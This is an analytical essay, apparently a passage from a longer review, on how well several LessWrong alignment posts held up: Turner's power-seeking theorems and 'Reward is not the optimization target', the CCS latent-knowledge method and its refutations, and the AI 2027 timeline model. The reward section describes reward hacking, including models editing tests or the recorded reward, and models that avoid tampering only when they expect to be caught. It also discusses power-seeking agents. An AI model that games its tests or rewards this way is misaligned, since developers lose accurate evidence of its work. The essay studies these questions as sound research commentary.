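In the example with four end states, the figure of three in four assumes that every end state is equally likely to be best, but developers don't choose rewards at random. If they design the rewards so that the left end state is best 70% of the time, most optimal agents will go left. The theorem is still true, but its assumption doesn't hold in this case.

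A commenter pointed out that Turner could have presented the theorem as good news, because an agent that keeps its options open avoids irreversible changes. Turner replied that the agent keeps its options open only until it chooses one. In the example, going right keeps three end states available, but the agent then chooses one and loses the other two.

In September 2021, Turner said on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that maximising an objective seemed an "unnatural or improper frame" for the properties people want from a very capable AI. His next paper on the subject, "Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power", dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. It assumes instead that they are retargetable, meaning that changing some setting, such as the reward, can redirect them towards different outcomes.

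The agent doesn't have to be optimal for the result to hold. With the same four end states, an agent that always chose the second-best would also go right three times in four, and so would one that always chose the worst. As long as the agent's choice depends only on the end states' rewards, the result follows from how many end states are on each side. But that count still doesn't measure how often real training would produce each goal.

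On his personal website, TurnTrout, Turner says the focus on optimal policies is misleading for thinking about alignment, and that the later paper has a chance of applying to realistic agents. In May 2023 he added a harsher note to the top of the original post, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He also warned that it could harm readers' intuitions because it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what rewards do in training.

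The first version of Turner's post made an unqualified claim that was false, and one example about college was enough to refute it. The post's theorems were true, but people gave them too much weight as evidence about trained systems. No counterexample can correct this second mistake, because the dispute is about whether the theorems' assumptions hold in the real world.

### What rewards do to a trained system

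In the same note, Turner recommended "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) to anyone who planned to read only one of his alignment posts. It was among the top five nominees in the review of 2022 posts. Turner had not withdrawn it, and it was his main reason for thinking less of the earlier post.

The post is about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards. People often assume that a system trained this way will want reward, as if the number were its goal. Turner argues that reward is better understood as something that shapes the system during training. In one common type of algorithm, the training program changes the network's parameters by

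change = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network assigns to action a in situation s. The symbol ∇ gives the direction of the parameter change that makes the action more likely, R is the reward, and α is the step size. A rewarded action becomes more likely in similar situations. The formula does not require the network to represent the reward, let alone want it.

Suppose developers train a model to write programs and reward it when its code passes a set of tests. At least three habits would earn full reward as long as the model can't tamper with anything.

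| What the model has learned to do | When it can edit the tests | When it can also edit the recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Write working code | Writes the code | Writes the code |
| Make the tests pass | May edit the tests | May edit the tests |
| Maximise the recorded reward | May edit the tests | Edits the record |

Only the last model has reward as its target. The developers can't tell from the training rewards alone which of the three models they have produced, so it is a mistake to assume it must be the last.

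The argument is disputed, and its title is stronger than the formula supports. The formula shows that a trained system need not pursue reward, but doesn't rule out that it will. Some systems clearly do aim at reward, or at a prediction of it, because their designers built them to search for the action with the highest predicted reward. A language model that understands how developers train it could also start choosing actions because they will be rewarded. If those actions earn more reward than the alternatives, training will strengthen the habit of thinking about reward.

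Critics can also argue that the distinction matters less as training becomes more thorough. If developers train the model in enough situations, including ones where tampering increases reward, only behaviour that gets a high reward will remain, regardless of the model's goals. Turner's side can answer that training never covers every situation, and that the three models in the table may behave very differently in a new one.

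Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developers didn't intend. AI developers and outside testers have reported many cases of it in language models since 2024, but these don't necessarily refute Turner's post. A model that edits its tests evidently hasn't learned simply to write working code, but it could be either of the other two models in the table, and only one of those pursues reward for its own sake. The formula also predicts that a model will cheat more often if it stumbles on a cheat during training and is rewarded for it.

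The evidence against Turner would be stronger if a model gave up an easy pass on its tests to change the recorded reward directly, without having practised anything similar in training. Developers would still need to rule out that it was imitating stories about AI systems that do this. A model that never took such an opportunity would be weak evidence for Turner, because it might expect to be caught.

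The dispute affects how much weight to give Turner's criticism of his own theorems. If trained systems usually pursue reward, modelling them as reward maximisers is more realistic than he now thinks. But the objection that developers don't choose rewards at random would still apply.

### When authors review themselves

In his self-review for the 2019 Review, about a year after publishing the power-seeking post, Turner wrote that he was still excited about its ideas, mathematics and implications. A little over two years later, he called the post practically irrelevant to alignment. Voters could reasonably take the self-review as his settled opinion, but his reassessment came too late to affect the vote.

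Kokotajlo's self-review came in time because he had made a reasoning error that he could find by working through his own model. Turner had to understand how training works differently before he changed his mind, and that took him more than a year.

Both authors' interests had also changed by the time they criticised their work. Kokotajlo had become more interested in other ways that AI could cause an irreversible loss of control, and thought the old discussion might no longer be very relevant. Turner had turned to the effects of training. An author who is still building on a post has more to lose by withdrawing it. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that an author who says nothing about a post still endorses it.

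Authors can also discover that they gave the wrong reasons. "Thoughts on Human Models", which warned against designing early advanced AI systems around models of human beings, tied for 76th place in the 2019 Review. After the results came out, a commenter went through the post's arguments and found most of them weak or incomplete. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote the post, replied that it had probably failed to communicate his true reason. He thought it would be very hard to separate safe reasoning about humans from dangerous reasoning about them, but that it might be much easier to keep a system on subjects such as better transistors and to notice if it began thinking about people at all. A colleague of Garrabrant's had considered the post one of the most valuable on alignment but never reviewed it, partly because praising a post without detailed reasons seemed uncouth.

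## Highly rated posts that later tests or critiques contradicted

Kokotajlo and Turner publicly acknowledged the flaws in their own posts. When an author doesn't, someone else has to repeat the experiment or examine the model in detail, which usually takes much longer than writing a comment. Others have done this for a 2022 method of finding knowledge in a language model, and for the forecasting model behind "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025.

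### Searching for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presented a method for telling true statements from false ones using a model's internal activations, without using its answers or any human labels. The method and the models it used are now long out of date, but few alignment ideas have such a full public record of hope, doubt and testing.

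The same month, Collin Burns (2022) argued in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* that a method which never relies on human judgement might keep working after models surpass people. People can't check the answers of a system that knows much more than they do, so training it on their approval may teach it to repeat human mistakes.

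The method is called contrast-consistent search (CCS).

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record its activations, the numbers that the network computes at one of its layers. Rescale the "Yes" and "No" groups separately, to remove the trace of the word itself.
3. Train a probe, a simple formula that turns the activations for each text into a number between 0 and 1. Call the two numbers p⁺ and p⁻.
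4. Choose the probe with the lowest total loss over all the questions, where the loss for one question is

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could also make this term zero by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises this. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25.

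CCS was on average 4% more accurate than asking the models directly, across six models and ten sets of questions. It also stayed accurate when the prompt led a model to give false answers. Burns's post had 123 points five days after publication, and ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted Burns and colleagues' paper for 2023.

Burns wrote that the results did not show that current models have beliefs in a meaningful sense, or that CCS could separate a model's beliefs from what a human would say. His hope depended on a guess that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth. If so, researchers could list them all and identify the right one with 1 to 3 bits of extra information, or perhaps 10, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates.

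### From early doubts to tests

Doubts about this guess appeared within weeks. Huben (2022), in *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, called the 4% gain too small and suggested that language models could have many truth-like features because they can play many roles. A commenter on Burns's post calculated that CCS closed only about half the gap between asking the model directly and training a probe with correct labels. The commenter also found it unsurprising that a model's activations would contain something close to the answer it was about to give.

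Another commenter gave a mathematical reason to expect many such features. If a model stores each fact along its own direction, with a positive value for the fact and a negative one for its denial, a probe can count each fact's positive side as either true or false and still be consistent. With three facts there are 2³ = 8 consistent probes, only one of which has every fact right, and with a hundred facts there are 2¹⁰⁰. The commenter thought real models were unlikely to store facts exactly like this but might well store groups of facts in a similar way, such as claims that one political party believes and another doesn't.

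Fabien Roger (2023) tested CCS in March of that year in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He first measured untrained probes with random settings, which averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. CCS doesn't determine which of its two answers means "true", so Burns and colleagues had chosen whichever reading scored better on the test questions. Untrained probes could therefore beat 50%, since one that was wrong 75% of the time counted as 75% right.

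Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, each time excluding the directions it had already found. After twenty rounds, accuracy had fallen only slightly. He concluded that identifying a model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits of information, enough to choose among about a million candidates.

He also found that probes often gave inconsistent answers to questions outside the training data. A probe that answers 0.4 to everything has a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, and the trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than that. The first figure in the original paper made the probes look much more consistent because it showed the training data, which the caption didn't mention.

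One of the paper's authors replied, conceding the point about the figure and saying the caption was already fixed in the conference version. He was less impressed by the point about random probes, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four errors in five. He also asked whether the twenty directions sorted statements into the same two groups, in which case the differences between them would hardly matter. One of Roger's own results gives this some support. When he removed a single direction, the difference between the average true and average false statement, every kind of probe did no better than guessing. The twenty probes may therefore have been detecting parts of one distinction instead of twenty competing versions of truth.

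### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The most damaging test came a year after the original work. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), from a group mostly at Google DeepMind, proved that the loss isn't specific to truth.

The proof builds a probe from any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. The probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it doesn't. In both cases the numbers add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is zero, the same as for a perfect truth probe.

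This shows only that such probes exist. A simple formula might be unable to express them, or training might still favour the probe for truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS learns in practice. They used prompts asking whether a film review was positive or negative, and randomly added "Banana" to the end of half of them and "Shed" to the end of the other half. With these words added, CCS did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. In many runs it instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

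Nobody would add those words by accident, so Farquhar and colleagues tried more natural prompts that included the randomly assigned opinion of a character called Alice. CCS then tended to predict Alice's opinion and ignore the review. That sounds like the failure Burns had worried about, in which the method finds what somebody else believes. But the prompts also described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and in a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her view several times. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probe may not have tracked Alice's beliefs, since checking whether two words in the prompt matched would have produced the same result.

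Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, made similar predictions to CCS although it ignores consistency. Scott Emmons had already noticed that it was about 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original paper's figures. Most of CCS's effectiveness apparently came from the pairs of texts, and little came from the loss, which had made the method philosophically appealing.

Under *Discussion: Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, the post that accompanied the paper, a reader questioned the critique too, pointing out that a probe for "Banana" alone would give both texts in a pair the same number and so have a high loss. One of the authors replied that the probe had learned a combination instead, high for "Banana" with a positive label or "Shed" with a negative one. The reader thought it would be shocking if models generally stored such combinations along separate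 directions. The author said unpublished plots supported the explanation in these experiments, but called the broader idea speculation.

In that post, Farquhar and his co-authors estimated a more than 95% chance that CCS would be of no direct use in aligning AI, and about a 70% chance that the same was true of the whole family of similar methods. A moderator helped the correction by curating the post, remarking that dozens of people had wanted to start research in this direction. The post had 149 points in 2025 or later, while the only early score on record for Burns's post is 123, after five days.

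### A failed method and a good review

In January 2024, during the review of 2022's posts, a researcher spent about eight hours reviewing Burns's post, partly because nobody else seemed to have done so. The lack of a review mattered because, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, only 168 of the 363 posts with enough votes to be reviewed reached the final vote.

The reviewer thought that CCS had not held up and that the paper had overstated its results, but gave the post a high rating, though not the highest. The reviewer's reasons were that the post was more careful than the paper, that it had drawn attention to an important problem, and that Burns had tried something others expected to fail. Someone else replied that many people had "dramatically overrated the empirical results", and that the ideas had spread much further as a result. This is a clear example of a post keeping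 its reputation for usefulness after its main method failed. The post still had no opening note about the later tests.

Research on the underlying problem continued. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could still recover the correct answers, even for problems harder than those used to train the probes. In *Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, described a new method for drawing out a model's abilities without human labels. On tasks covering common misconceptions, mathematics and judgements of helpfulness, the method was competitive with training on human labels.

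So interest in probing, and in methods that don't need labels, outlasted CCS. But success on questions about arithmetic and common myths, whose answers people can check, doesn't show whether any of these methods would recover knowledge that no human has.

### A curve that reaches infinity

"AI 2027" is a story about AI systems taking over AI research during 2027, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They supported the story with a computer model forecasting when AI would become a superhuman programmer. Two months later, titotal (2025) criticized the model at great length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which got 286 points on the EA Forum.

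Much of it concerned the model's assumption about time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the longest tasks the system can complete reasonably often. Growth is exponential if the horizon doubles at a constant rate, such as every five months. The AI 2027 model gave substantial weight to a faster, "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

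If the first doubling takes T months, the next takes 0.9T, the one after that 0.81T, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 10T. Infinitely many doublings therefore take ten times as long as the first. If the first takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months.

This limit doesn't depend on the starting level. The table shows how long a system would take to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) from three starting levels if the first doubling takes five months.

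| Horizon at the start | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7.4 | 37 months | 27 months |
| 1 second | 19.2 | 96 months | 43 months |
| 1 millisecond | 29.2 | 146 months | 48 months |

A starting time horizon of one millisecond is 3.6 million times shorter than one of an hour, yet on the superexponential curve it delays the forecast arrival by only 21 months. The forecast therefore depends very little on measured ability and mostly on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With a 5% reduction, the curve would reach infinity after 100 months, and with 20%, after 25.

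An AI system might have an infinite time horizon, meaning no maximum task length, if it could work on a problem as people do over years, by breaking it into parts, checking progress and starting again. Anyone who expects such a system to exist someday must expect the horizon to become infinite at some date, which can't happen on an exponential curve. This is a fair reason to consider curves whose doubling times shrink, but it doesn't support any particular rate of shrinking. Past data can test the rate to some extent, because earlier doublings must have taken longer. If doublings now take five months and each takes 10% less time than the last, the one ten doublings ago took about 14 months.

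### The authors' reply

Lifland had checked a draft of the critique for errors. He had also released an updated model on 8 June, eleven days before the critique appeared. titotal thought the update improved on some of the points criticised, but that most of the objections still applied. In the LessWrong copy of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal reports that Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and promised several changes to the model's documentation. titotal also advises readers to be sceptical of every blog post, including the critique itself.

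Lifland replied publicly that the model was imperfect but still the "least bad" one available. Publishing it let others see where the forecast came from and criticise it, as titotal had done. titotal held that nobody should base decisions on a model unless it has a strong theoretical justification or fits existing data well. A commenter asked which existing model met that standard. The question is reasonable, but the best available model can still be unreliable, and it may be better to acknowledge a wide range of possible dates than to adopt the precise ones it produces.

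Others took positions in between. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomes the substance of the critique but argues that it sometimes demands too close a match with past data, and objects to the word "bad" in the critique's title. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the critique and defends the use of imperfect forecasts. Its author had earlier explored the simulation and set the probability of superexponential growth to almost zero because it looked suspicious, but had not noticed or written about how strange the curve was. Steven Byrnes had likewise said little at first when he doubted Cannell's claim about wires.

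In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model that put the full automation of programming years later than the old one had. Early in 2026, its members compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated that measurable progress had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

### A bad argument for a possible conclusion

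None of this shows that the scenario's dates are wrong. As of October 2026, most of its main events are still in the future. Suppose a reader thought there was a 20% chance of superhuman AI programmers by the end of 2027, then raised this to 50% because of the model. The reader should return to about 20%, or to whatever the other evidence now supports, after learning that the curve was poorly justified. Dropping to zero would be a mistake, because the critique only weakens one argument for the forecast.

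The argument would still be flawed if superhuman programmers arrived in 2027, because the curve gives nearly the same date for systems millions of times less capable. A forecaster may be right by luck, or because of good judgement that the formal model failed to capture.

Tests of CCS contradicted Burns's claim that the method's loss would pick out truth because few other features are consistent. His broader conclusion, that researchers could probably find a superhuman model's beliefs without supervision, may still turn out to be true. But the claim about the loss was a step in his argument that experiments could refute, so the verdict on CCS is much firmer than any verdict on AI 2027 can be yet.

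| | Latent knowledge | AI 2027 timelines model |
|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2022 | April 2025 |
| Score | 123 after five days | 286 for the critique, on the EA Forum |
| Early sound objection | Huben, December 2022 | titotal, June 2025 |
| Test | Roger, March 2023; Farquhar and colleagues, December 2023 | The authors' own comparison with events, early 2026 |
| Correction | New figure caption in the paper | Updated model in June 2025, new model in December 2025 |
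| Annual review | Long review in January 2024, favourable to the post but not to CCS | Nominations due in December 2026 |

In both cases the mistake was in the interpretation. CCS reached the accuracies that Burns and his co-authors reported, and the superexponential curve follows from its assumption, so a reader who checked only the numbers would have found little wrong. To find the important objections, a reader had to ask what else could have produced the same accuracy, or what the curve would predict from an absurd starting point.

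In both cases, voters also rewarded the critics generously.

### Why these cases can't give an error rate

People look for mistakes mainly in posts that many others have read, so the mistakes found in the CCS, AI 2027, brain efficiency and power-seeking posts don't show that highly rated posts are often wrong.

Suppose that LessWrong has 100 technical posts with high karma, of which 10% contain a serious error, and 1,000 with low karma, of which 30% do. If critics examine 50 of the high-karma posts and 10 of the others, they will find about five errors in the first group and three in the second. A list of the known errors would then include more from high-karma posts, even though those posts are only a third as likely to contain one.

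A high-karma post with no known error may never have been checked. The annual review doesn't solve this, because volunteers choose which posts to review. The analyses of karma against review votes, pingbacks and language-model grades compare one kind of opinion with another, and none of them checks a random sample of posts for errors.

An audit that did so would first draw posts at random from high and low ranges of karma, matched by subject and year. Someone would write down each post's central claim, and two specialists would assess it without seeing the score, the comments or, as far as possible, the author's name. They would need separate categories for a false claim, a faulty argument for a claim that may be true, and a post with no testable claim. Posts that mainly offer a new concept would often fall into the last category, and counting them as correct would overstate the site's accuracy.

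The main obstacle is probably the time required. If 10% of high-karma posts and 20% of low-karma ones contained a serious error, the audit would need about 200 posts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The reviewer of Burns's post took eight hours. At that rate, having two specialists assess each post would take 6,400 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Some posts would take far longer because checking them would require new experiments, as it did for Farquhar and colleagues.

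A smaller audit could still give readers a starting estimate of how often high-karma posts contain serious errors, which a collection of famous mistakes can't provide. If specialists checked 100 randomly chosen high-karma posts and found serious errors in ten, the true rate would probably be between 6% and 17%. Showing whether karma separates sound posts from unsound ones would require checking low-karma posts too.
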